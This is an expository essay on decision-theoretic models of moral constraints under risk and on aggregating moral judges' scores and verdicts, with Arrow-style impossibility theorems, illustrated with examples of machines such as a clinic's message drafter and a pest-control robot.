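According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the limit should apply to each person who holds a right. Each skier has a claim not to face too high a risk of being killed while innocent. Shooting both skiers leaves each one's risk no higher than 0.04, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. The reply also helps justify courts, which will certainly punish some innocent people but can keep the risk to each defendant low.

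The problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Suppose a defendant faces two unrelated charges, with a 0.04 chance of innocence on each. Each conviction is allowed on its own, but together they give him a 0.0784 chance of being wrongly punished at least once. Huemer accepts that such cases are rarer than cases with several possible victims. They are more common for a machine that works for the same person every day. If an email assistant runs a small risk of exposing its user's secrets with each message, the total risk soon becomes large.

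Huemer's stronger objection is that a limit on the risk to each person can favour much worse acts. In his example, the limit is a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end the war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took.

| Joe's option | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | Impermissible |
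| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants (10%) or all combatants | 10% | May be permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants | 10% | May be permissible |

If Joe must either shoot the brother or destroy a city, then under this view he must destroy the city. Doing so will certainly kill a million innocent people, but nobody knows which million.

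A defender could add a limit on the total number of people an act is expected to wrong. That would rule out destroying a city, but it would also rule out a large court system, and it would no longer reflect what is owed to each person individually. Sven Ove Hansson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, instead holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Courts might meet that standard, but it gives the person aiming at the skiers no definite limit.

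### Lexical priority under risk

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) explains why an infinite penalty fails to make a score-maximiser respect an absolute prohibition. In its example, a doctor must choose among three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. An infinite penalty multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinite, so all three drugs tie and the doctor may choose the most dangerous.

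*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) defends lexical priority using decision theory. On Smith's account of the proposal, each outcome gets a list of numbers, one for each level of priority. If a death is worth ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache ⟨0, −1⟩, any number of headaches is better than one death, because the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal. The three drugs no longer tie. Their expected values begin with −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor must choose the safest.

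However, this method still forbids a short drive to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, because the drive carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident. Lee-Stronach therefore ignores outcomes that are too unlikely to matter, meaning those whose probability is below a *de minimis* threshold. Barrington (2022) calls this strategy "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*.

Smith objects that the results depend on how the designers divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose you are deciding whether to hand a friend a pill from a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and the threshold below which you may ignore an outcome is one in 5 million. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and you may not hand over a pill. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability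 of one in 10 million, so you may ignore all ten and hand over a pill.

The skier case has the same problem. Shooting both skiers has three possible bad outcomes: only Skier 1 is innocent (probability 0.0384), only Skier 2 is innocent (0.0384), or both are (0.0016). Each probability is below a threshold of 0.05, so the double shooting passes if the outcomes are listed separately. But it fails if they are combined as "at least one is innocent", which has a probability of 0.0784.

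Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible doesn't help with the pills, because each painkiller then has a probability of one in 10 million too, and the method discards every outcome. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely one. But the result still depends on how the outcomes are grouped. If all the painkillers form one outcome, each poisoned pill is very improbable by comparison and is ignored, but if each painkiller is a separate outcome, every pill is equally likely and none is ignored.

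Smith's own remedy is to ignore *abnormal* outcomes, meaning those that would require special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need explaining, perhaps by a brake failure. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would need no such explanation, however finely we divide the outcomes. This gives stable verdicts, but it seems to forbid too much. Picking the one poisoned pill in a trillion would need no special explanation either, so a machine that gave lives lexical priority could never hand out pills from that pile, however many headaches they would cure. The same would apply to any device with a known random failure rate.

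In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach looks for decision rules that permit some risky acts, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The rules must also meet a fourth condition: when one act is less wrongful than another and otherwise equally good, it alone must be permissible in a forced choice between them. Fixed limits on risk fail this condition because, for example, a limit of 0.05 forbids both acts if the only options carry risks of 0.06 and 0.9.

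Lexical priority meets all the conditions, even without a de minimis threshold. But it meets the requirement to permit some risky acts only because the least risky option may still carry some risk. That requirement is weak, and meeting it doesn't make the drive to the pharmacy permissible.

Capped benefits also meet the conditions, and they can make the drive permissible. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, develops this approach within orthodox expected utility theory. With the encyclopedia's cap of 100 and penalty of 1,000, a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10%. The skier case shows a problem with this approach. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 10), which gives 50 points for ten lives and about 67 for twenty. Each shot carries an expected penalty of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. Shooting one skier gains a net 10 points, but shooting the other as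 well adds only 17 points of benefit and another 40 of penalty. Under this approach, you should therefore save one group and let the other die, even though both groups are in the same position.

This doesn't violate Huemer's version of agglomeration, because each shot is permissible only if you don't take the other. But whether you may rescue the second group then depends on how many people you have already saved.

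Lee-Stronach justifies both approaches by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If torturing a child makes others happy, the wrong cancels some or all of the moral value of their happiness. This plausibly justifies disregarding the benefits of an act known to be wrong, but it is less clear how much of the benefit a mere risk of wrongdoing should cancel. If only actual wrongdoing cancels a benefit, a 1% risk leaves 99% of the expected benefit intact, and if benefits have no upper limit, a large enough one could justify any risk short of certainty.

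### Tarsney's threshold

Tarsney tries to derive a risk limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if the same coin lands heads. The heads ticket may turn out better, but the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Tarsney argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose a dominated option.

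In his main example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house during the game. Apart from any promise, watching the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Breaking a promise is worth −∞ and keeping one is worth +∞. If the probability that you promised is 0.5, the chances of reaching each level are as follows.

| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
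|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates, so you must help Petunia. If the probability of a promise is 0.49, going to the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has only a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates. The limit of 0.5 therefore follows from the comparison and isn't arbitrary. It falls to 0.4 in a variant where your team may lose and spoil your afternoon.

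The derivation depends on giving infinite credit for keeping the promise. If painting were worth only 5 even when you had promised, it would never reach 20, and it would dominate the game only if the promise were certain. For a prohibition such as "never lie", it is not obvious why every truthful reply should earn infinite credit. Tarsney notes that enough background uncertainty about the value of both options removes the need for this assumption and can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. But then the limit depends on how much background uncertainty there is.

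A limit of 0.5 is also far too lax for serious prohibitions. Tarsney grants that a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing the innocent just because the probability of doing so is only 0.49. He presents dominance as a minimum requirement, to which deontologists may add stricter ones. Dominance alone therefore can't explain why the skier's guilt must be 95% certain.

To deal with agglomeration, Tarsney proposes that risk limits apply only to single choices, so a series of acts is permissible if each choice in it is. He argues that shooting both skiers with one bullet involves two choices as long as you could have shot either one alone. But if the only possible shot kills both, you face one choice with a risk of 0.0784, which exceeds the 0.05 limit, so the shot is forbidden. Whether you may kill both skiers then depends on whether you could have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is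 extremely counterintuitive.

He defends accepting this drawback by arguing that absolutists can't avoid a similar one. Suppose it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so independently, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. One person may presumably do this a thousand times over her life, or all at once with a thousand buttons, or with a master button that has the same effect as pressing all thousand. It seems to make no difference if the master button is the only one, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she knows their names. If so, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism denies.

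An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the step from having a thousand buttons and the master button to having only the master button. In software, a programmer could easily exploit this distinction by splitting up a batch job. If a risk limit applies to each command, it might forbid one job that affects a thousand people but permit a thousand separate commands with the same effects.

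### Multiplying the penalty by the probability

Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weight and lexical priority. If the weight against an act that is certainly of type K is a finite W, the weight against an act with probability p of being K is p × W. The prohibition is then a finite penalty again, adjusted for risk.

Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as letting 200 people die, and the death of a deliberate attacker counts for nothing. Shooting a skier who has a 0.04 chance of being innocent then carries an expected loss equivalent to 8 lives and saves 10. Shooting both skiers doubles these figures to 16 and 20, whether it takes one bullet or two. The same calculation works for a thousand shots, since each adds its own expected loss and benefit. Errors near the threshold also do less damage. If the estimated chance of innocence rises from 0.049 to 0.051, the verdict on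 a shot changes, but its expected value falls only from 0.2 lives to −0.2.

This approach fits *threshold deontology*, the view that constraints hold in ordinary cases but can be overridden when enough is at stake. The encyclopedia suggests that a constraint that can be overridden to save 1,000 lives can be modelled by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. Choosing this number also determines how much certainty the machine needs before it acts. If it requires certainty c before shooting to save ten people, the penalty must equal 10/(1 − c) lives.

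| Certainty of guilt required to save ten people | Killing a known innocent is permissible to save more than |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 people |
| 0.99 | 1,000 people |
| 0.999 | 10,000 people |

The required certainty also falls as the stakes rise. With a penalty of 200 lives, a machine that could save 101 people would shoot a skier who was as likely to be innocent as guilty. Designers who find this unacceptable can raise the penalty, but a higher penalty would also rule out more of the small risks they want to allow.

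Expected scoring thus avoids paralysis, agglomeration failures and disputes over how to divide up outcomes, but it no longer guarantees that some acts are never permissible. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Eight years earlier, Huemer had argued that rights can still outweigh benefits in all but extreme circumstances, and that it is unclear what evidence supports an absolute prohibition over a very strong one.

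The encyclopedia raises the further objection that standard expected utility theory values an outcome without regard to how probable it was or what else might have happened. If a driver speeds past a school and by luck hits nobody, the outcome counts the same as if the driver had driven safely. A deontologist may say the driver wronged the children just by endangering them. Designers can partly meet this objection by treating reckless endangerment as a wrong with its own penalty, but then they must decide what level of risk counts as reckless, which brings back a threshold.

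A finite penalty has a more practical weakness if people can deceive the machine, because false evidence that 1,001 lives depend on a killing can outweigh a penalty of 1,000. Exaggerating the stakes doesn't work against a filter, which excludes acts of type K regardless of their benefits, but a deceiver may still be able to disguise such an act as something else.

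## Should a group pool its scores or its verdicts?

Designers often take a machine's moral scores from several judges. The judges might be ethicists, users, different language models, or moral theories weighted by how credible they seem. The designers can pool the scores and then apply a cut-off, or they can pool the verdicts after each judge has applied the cut-off.

The result can depend on whether the group pools its scores or its verdicts. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example asks three ethicists to score draft messages to patients from 0 to 10 and sets the cut-off at 5.

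| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Votes to permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Draft 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

If the clinic averages the scores first, it forbids Draft 1 and permits Draft 2. If it counts votes, it does the opposite. The average depends on how far each score lies from the cut-off, while a vote depends only on which side the score is on.

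Which order is better depends largely on why a judge gives an extreme score. Judge 3 may have given Draft 1 a zero because it reveals another patient's name, which the other two judges overlooked. A majority vote would then ignore the most important information the panel has. But Judge 3 may instead be exaggerating. If his honest score is 4, reporting it brings the average to about 5.3 and the draft passes, whereas reporting 0 blocks it. Under a majority vote he gains nothing by exaggerating, because every score below 5 counts as one vote against.

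The two methods can disagree only when the average score is above 2.5 and below 7.5. With an odd number of judges, the majority forbids a draft when more than half score it below 5. Even if all the others give it 10, the average stays below 7.5. By the same reasoning, the average must be above 2.5 if the majority permits the draft.

### The median and majority judgment

With an odd number of judges, the clinic gets the same result from a majority vote as from pooling the scores by their median, the middle score. With three judges, the median reaches the cut-off exactly when at least two scores do, which means that at least two judges permit the draft. The same argument works for any odd number of judges and any cut-off. Draft 1 has a median of 6 and passes, while Draft 2 has a median of 4 and fails, as in the vote.

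The median is the only pooled score that matches the majority verdict at every possible cut-off, because some cut-off would separate any other score from the median. Other voting rules correspond to other positions in the ordered list of scores. The lowest score matches a rule that requires unanimity to permit an option, and the highest matches a rule that lets any one judge permit it.

With an even number of judges, there are two middle scores. If four judges give 8, 6, 4 and 2, the usual median is 5, which passes, although the judges are split two against two. Designers who want to require a strict majority can use the lower middle score instead. In this example it is 4, so the option fails. With four judges, the lower middle score reaches the cut-off only if at least three of them permit the option.

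Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, defend *majority judgment*, a voting method based on the same idea. Voters grade every candidate in words, and each candidate's overall grade is the middle one. In 2015, a jury of six at Université Paris-Dauphine used the method to rank six applicants for doctoral fellowships. One applicant received two grades of Excellent, two of Very Good, one Good and one Passable. Her two middle grades were both Very Good, so her overall grade was Very Good.

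Another student also had an overall grade of Very Good, with one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. To break the tie, the method sets aside each student's highest and lowest grade. The second student's remaining grades were all Very Good, while the first student's ranged from Excellent to Good. Neither range was clearly better, so the method ranked the second student higher for having more agreement among the jury. A jury that only wanted to know which students were at least Good would not have needed the tie-break, and five of the six students met that standard.

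Unlike the average, the median also works with grades that are only ordinal. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) assumes that scientists give competing theories grades of this kind.

Critics object that majority judgment can contradict a majority vote between two candidates. The next two drafts show how.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
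| Draft 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Judges 1 and 2 prefer Draft 3, but Draft 4 has the higher median. Balinski and Laraki reply that the majority vote is at fault in such cases. Ranked from highest to lowest, Draft 4's scores are 9, 7 and 2 and Draft 3's are 8, 5 and 2, so Draft 4 equals or beats Draft 3 at every position. Balinski and Laraki also prove that, among methods that evaluate candidates and meet conditions like those usually given for majority rule, only majority judgment agrees with majority rule whenever voters are polarised, meaning that the higher a voter grades one candidate, the lower that voter grades the other.

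With a cut-off of 6 for permissibility, two judges permit Draft 4 and only one permits Draft 3. A majority can therefore prefer an option that most judges forbid to one that most judges permit. The clinic can't learn which drafts are acceptable by asking judges to compare them.

### Arrow's theorem

Pooling becomes harder if the judges only rank the options. Suppose one judge ranks them x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, two of the three judges then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they do not identify a best option.

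The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends far beyond majority voting. In the version for rankings without ties, suppose that there are at least three options and that a method turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose it also meets two conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if every judge ranks x above y, so does the group.
- *Independence*: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each judge orders x and y.

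Arrow's theorem implies that the method must then be a dictatorship, meaning the group ranking always copies one particular judge's ranking. Majority voting on each pair meets both conditions and isn't a dictatorship, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) applies this framework to theories on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. Adler lets the group ranking leave some options uncompared and requires it to treat all advisers equally. If there are more than two options and the advisers may disagree in any way, only the method he calls the Unanimity Rule meets his conditions. A machine that followed this rule could not compare x, y and z in the example above, because no pair has the same order in all three rankings. It would have to treat all three as permissible or find some other basis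 for choosing.

### What approval and score voting need

In approval voting, each judge sorts the options into approved and not approved, and the group ranks the options by their number of approvals. In score voting, each judge gives every option a number, and the group ranks the options by their totals. Neither method can produce a cycle, because each ranks the options by a single number. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to either method, because the judges submit approvals or scores instead of rankings.

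Pairwise majority votes produce no cycles when judges cast approval ballots. Judges who approve both x and y, or neither, express no preference between them, so the majority prefers x to y exactly when x has more approvals in total. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, in *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, describe approval voting, score voting and majority judgment as methods that limit how many levels a judge's ranking may have. An approval ballot has at most two levels, approved and not approved.

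The judges' marks must also stay the same when other options are added or removed, to keep the group's comparison of two options independent of those others. The following scores show what happens when the marks change.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| y | 8 | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Here y wins, and removing z should make no difference. But suppose every judge always gives 10 to the best available option and 0 to the worst. Without z, Judges 1 and 2 lower their score for y from 8 to 0, and x wins 20 to 10. Approval voting has the same problem if judges approve every option they score above their own average. With all three options, y gets three approvals and x gets two. Without z, Judges 1 and 2 approve only x, and x wins two to one.

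Score voting also requires a point to mean the same amount for every judge. If Judge 3 multiplied all his scores by ten to put them on a scale from 0 to 100, his opinion would nearly always decide the result. Approval voting prevents this by giving each judge one vote per option, but the result still depends on where each judge sets the threshold for approval.

### When judges use different cut-offs

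Balinski and Laraki want voters to share a "common language of grades". The philosopher Michael Morreau warned in 2016 that differences between people's grading thresholds can undermine collective judgement. *The wisdom of collective grading* addresses this problem. Suppose three judges estimate the merit of two drafts on a shared scale but report only whether each draft is acceptable.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
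|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own cut-off | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Merit of Draft 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Merit of Draft 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Draft 6 gets two votes and Draft 5 gets one, so the clinic sends Draft 6. With a common cut-off of 5, Draft 5 would get two votes and Draft 6 none. Draft 5 also has the higher median score, 7 against 3, but the clinic can no longer use the median to decide because it receives only the verdicts.

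If the designers know nothing about the judges' cut-offs, they can learn from a judge's grades only which options she considers better than others. Even a ten-grade scale then gives them no more information than a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again if they want to know which options the group thinks better.

How much this matters depends on why the cut-offs differ. If Judge 1 simply uses the word "acceptable" more strictly than the others, the designers should correct for it, for example by having the judges grade the same practice cases. This is easy with software judges, because designers can run each one on thousands of cases. But Judge 1 may believe that patients are owed a higher standard. In that case his cut-off is part of his moral view, and correcting it would replace his verdict with someone else's.

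Different cut-offs can even be useful. Morreau later developed a method called supergrading, and argues in *Supergrading* that diverse standards let the method distinguish more of the items it ranks. A simple count of approvals shows how this is possible. Suppose three judges agree that four drafts have merits of 2, 4, 6 and 9. If all three use a cut-off of 5, the drafts get 0, 0, 3 and 3 approvals. If their cut-offs are 3, 5 and 8, the drafts get 0, 1, 2 and 3 approvals, which reveals the whole ranking.

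### When no class may be empty

If judges sort the options instead of ranking them, the group can vote on each option separately. This always gives a verdict on every option, but it may leave one of the classes empty. A series of theorems shows that guaranteeing that no class is empty requires major compromises.

Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, consider a society that must decide which of its members belong to some group, such as the Jews entitled to naturalise under Israel's Law of Return. Every member has an opinion about every member. They all agree that somebody belongs and somebody doesn't, and the official answer must respect this. Majority voting can violate this requirement. In a society of three, if one person says that only 1 and 2 belong, another says only 1 and 3, and the third says only 2 and 3, each person gets two votes, so everyone belongs.

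Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem has two conditions, given here in terms of permissibility. Unanimity requires the group to put an option in a class if all the judges do. Independence requires the group's verdict on an option to depend only on the judges' verdicts on that option. Kasher and Rubinstein state that only dictatorships meet both conditions when each of the two classes must contain at least one option.

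The proof for three options is short. A group of judges is *winning* for an option if the panel permits that option whenever exactly those judges permit it. Unanimity implies that the group of all judges is winning for every option and the empty group is winning for none.

1. Let a group S permit only a out of a and b, and let all the other judges permit only b. Every judge has now used both classes, so they may all permit c or all forbid it. If they all permit c, so does the panel, which must therefore forbid a or b. If they all forbid c, the panel must permit a or b. By independence, its verdicts on a and b are the same in both cases, so it permits exactly one of them. Hence S wins for a exactly when the other judges lose for b. Since this holds for every pair of options, the same groups win for all three, and whenever we split the judges into two groups, exactly one of them wins.
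2. Suppose S and T both win. Let S permit a, let T permit b, and let everyone outside the overlap of S and T permit c. No judge permits all three options or none. The panel permits a and b, so it must forbid c. The judges outside the overlap therefore lose, which means that the overlap wins.
3. Take the smallest winning group and suppose it has at least two members. Pick one of them. Either she wins alone, or everyone else wins, and then the overlap of everyone else with the smallest group also wins. Both cases produce a smaller winning group, which is impossible. The smallest winning group therefore has one member. Every group that contains her wins, because otherwise the remaining judges would win and their overlap with her, which is empty, would win too. She is the dictator.

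This argument also proves Arrow's theorem for three options without ties. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) represents a ranking as a list of yes-or-no answers about pairs of options. For three options, the questions are whether x is above y, whether y is above z, and whether z is above x. Anyone with a ranking answers yes to one or two of these questions, so a ranking sorts them into two nonempty classes.

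The proof works only with three or more options. With two options and two classes, each judge must permit one option and forbid the other. If the number of judges is odd, a majority that permits one option also forbids the other, so majority voting always fills both classes. *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) identifies every rule that works in this case. Designers may judge one option by any rule that adopts the judges' verdict when they all agree, as long as the other option always gets the opposite verdict.

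Other theorems extend the result to more classes and weaker conditions. Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, cover three or more classes, such as impermissible, permissible and praiseworthy. One of their examples is a panel of astronomers sorting distant objects into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and everything else. They defend independence because it makes the group's classification easier to compute and harder to manipulate.

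Cailloux and colleagues replace unanimity with *citizen sovereignty*, which requires only that, for any option and any class, some combination of opinions puts that option in that class. The rule must then follow one judge, but it may relabel her classes. For example, it could permit whatever she forbids and forbid whatever she permits, a reversal that unanimity rules out.

A group can avoid dictatorship by using majority voting if it accepts that a class will sometimes be empty. Suppose three judges sort three options, and each judge is equally likely to choose any of the six sortings that fill both classes. Majority voting then leaves a class empty in 12 of the 216 cases, or about 5.6%. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of judges grows.

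In *Classification aggregation*, Filmus (2026) supposes that the judges choose their sortings independently and at random, from a distribution that includes every allowed sorting and treats the classes symmetrically. He proves that if an independent rule fills every class with a high enough probability, and no option goes into the same class nearly every time, the rule almost always agrees with a dictator whose classes may be relabelled. The required probability doesn't depend on the number of judges, so adding judges doesn't avoid the result.

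| Result | Number of classes and options | Conditions besides independence | The rule must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Rubinstein | Two classes, at least three options | Unanimity, no empty class | A dictatorship |
| Maniquet and Mongin | At least three classes, at least as many options | Unanimity, no empty class | A dictatorship |
| Cailloux and colleagues | At least two classes, more options than classes | Citizen sovereignty, no empty class | A dictatorship, perhaps with relabelled classes |
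| Filmus | At least two classes, at least as many options, except two of each | Classes rarely empty, no option nearly always in the same class | Close to a dictatorship, perhaps with relabelled classes |

One way out is to give up independence. Kasher and Rubinstein mention a rule that selects whoever gets the most votes, with a fixed answer if everybody ties. Cailloux and colleagues give the example of choosing the complete sorting that the most judges submitted. Under this rule, the verdict on an option can change even if no judge changes her mind about it, because judges who change their minds about other options can make a different sorting the most popular.

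For permissibility, however, the simplest solution is to drop the requirement that both classes have members. If the judges permit every draft, the clinic has no reason to forbid one. Once either class may be empty, majority voting on each option meets unanimity and independence and treats all the judges equally. An empty class is a problem only when it is the permissible one, because the machine then has no permitted option.

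### Keeping at least one option permissible

Suppose each judge permits at least one option, and the designers want the panel to do the same. This weaker requirement doesn't force a dictatorship. The panel could permit every option that at least one judge permits. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and it always permits at least one option.

Dokow and Holzman give a general test for when a requirement forces a dictatorship. In their test, an arrow runs from one verdict to another if, given suitable verdicts on the remaining options, the first verdict forces the second. The requirement forces a dictatorship exactly when the arrows lead from every verdict to every other, directly or in several steps, and the requirement does more than fix whether certain numbers of yes verdicts are odd or even.

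If a panel must permit at least one of three options and forbid at least one, forbidding a can force it to permit b, permitting b can force it to forbid c, and forbidding c can force it to permit a. Such chains connect all the verdicts. If the panel must permit at least one option but may permit them all, forbidding one option can force it to permit another, but permitting an option never forces another verdict. The chains therefore stop there, and other rules are possible.

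A natural family of rules sets a quota q and permits an option if at least q judges do. If there are n judges and m options, and each judge permits at least one option, then some option must get at least n/m votes to permit it, rounded up. Any quota up to that number therefore leaves at least one option permissible. With a higher quota, the permissible set can be empty, because the judges may each permit only one option and spread their votes as evenly as possible.

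| Judges | Needed for a majority | Highest safe quota with 2 options | With 3 options | With 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

With an odd number of judges, a majority is always a safe quota for two options, but never for three or more unless there is only one judge. If there are three options and each of three judges permits a different one, every option has one vote for and two against, so the majority forbids all three.

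A higher quota is safe when judges permit more options. If each of n judges permits at least k of the m options, some option gets at least nk/m votes, rounded up. Majority voting is therefore safe whenever every judge permits more than half of the options.

Setting the quota at the highest safe level for each menu has two disadvantages. With nine judges and four options, the panel may permit something that six of the judges forbid. The quota also falls as the menu grows, which violates alpha, the principle that a permissible option should stay permissible when other options are removed. For example, an option that two of five judges permit fails in a menu of two, where the quota is three, but passes with a third option of any kind, because the quota drops to two.

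Designers can avoid this by keeping the quota fixed and, if no option reaches it, passing those with the most votes, much as a fixed cut-off on scores can fall back on the top-scoring options. This gives up independence, since an option with one vote passes only if no other option has more votes.

When three judges each permit a different option, the fallback permits all three. The case is symmetrical, so any rule that treats judges equally and options equally must either permit all three or forbid all three. *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation* uses symmetrical cases like this one to show that equal treatment is often impossible when no class may be empty, even if independence is not required. With at least three classes and more options than classes, equal treatment is impossible whenever the number of judges is divisible by some whole number from 2 up to the number of options.

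Another solution is to include one option that every judge permits, such as asking the patient's doctor, so that the permissible set can't be empty under any quota. This works only if the judges find that option acceptable in every situation, including emergencies in which the doctor can't be reached.

### A rule with two conditions

When each judge gives one score and the group uses the median, the verdict is the same whether the group pools the scores first or applies the cutoff first. The order can matter when the judges must also combine several criteria. Suppose the clinic permits a draft only if it is both honest enough and harmless enough, and the three judges assess it as follows.

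| | Honest enough? | Harmless enough? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges finds the draft honest enough, and a majority finds it harmless enough, so the draft is permissible under the clinic's rule. But a majority also finds it impermissible. Every judge applies the rule correctly, yet the three majority verdicts are inconsistent with it. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*, or the doctrinal paradox.

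The same problem arises with scores. If each yes becomes a 7 and each no a 3, the cut-off is 5, and the lower of the two criteria decides, then the medians for honesty and harmlessness are both 7 and the draft passes. If the clinic instead takes each judge's lower value first, it gets 7, 3 and 3, with a median of 3, and the draft fails. Averaging also gives different results, since the lower of the two averages is about 5.7, which passes, while the average of the lower values is about 4.3, which fails. The order doesn't matter for some combinations. If the clinic adds the criteria and averages the judges, the draft scores about 11.3 either way, but honesty and harmlessness no longer have separate minimums. If it takes the lowest value at both steps, the draft scores 3 either way, but a draft then passes only if every judge finds it acceptable on both criteria.

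The panel can pool the judges' views on the two conditions and then apply the rule, or it can let each judge apply the rule and pool the final verdicts. Mongin calls these the premiss-based and conclusion-based approaches. Which is stricter depends on the rule. When an option must meet both conditions, the conclusion-based approach is stricter, because a majority for permission is also a majority for each condition. When either condition is enough, the premiss-based approach is stricter. For example, suppose the clinic may share a patient's data if she has consented or if there is an emergency. One judge believes only that she has consented, another believes only that there is an emergency, and the third believes neither. The conclusion-based approach permits sharing, because two of the three judges would allow it, but the premiss-based approach forbids it, because two of the three reject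 each ground.

The premiss-based approach lets the machine explain its verdict by citing findings that the majority supports. It also lets designers ask different experts about different conditions, such as a doctor about harm. The conclusion-based approach is better when what matters is whether most judges can accept the act itself, since they may agree that the act is wrong but disagree about why.

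Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) describes how an impossibility theorem by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit led to a series of more general ones. Filmus states that, for a rule that requires both conditions, a panel that decides all three questions separately, respects unanimity and is always consistent must be an *oligarchy*. This means there is a fixed group of judges, and the panel answers yes to a question exactly when everyone in that group does.

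An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If it includes all the judges, it treats them equally and requires unanimity for every yes. In the example, a panel that required unanimity would find the draft neither honest enough nor harmless enough, and would forbid it. The verdicts are consistent, but any judge can block any draft, and if each judge blocks a different one, the clinic may have no draft left to send.

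## What should be done when moral theories disagree about what is permissible?

A machine can consult moral theories instead of human judges. Designers who can't decide between two theories can give each a *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and look for an action that makes sense given both. Philosophers call being unsure which theory is right *moral uncertainty*, to distinguish it from uncertainty about facts.

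Suppose a pest-control machine finds mice in a grain store. It can poison them (A) or drive them out with a deterrent that costs the owner more (B). Its designers have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only human interests matter, and 0.4 in a theory on which the suffering of mice matters too. Under each theory, each option has a *choiceworthiness*, a number for how strongly the theory favours it, and is permissible if that number is positive.

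| Option | Human-only theory (0.6) | Animal-inclusive theory (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Poison | +1 | −50 | 0.6 | −19.4 |
| B: Deterrent | −1 | +1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If the designers combine the theories' verdicts, the machine uses the poison, because using the poison is more likely to be permissible. If they instead combine the strengths of the theories' judgements, the machine uses the deterrent, because using the poison would be gravely wrong if the animal-inclusive theory is correct.

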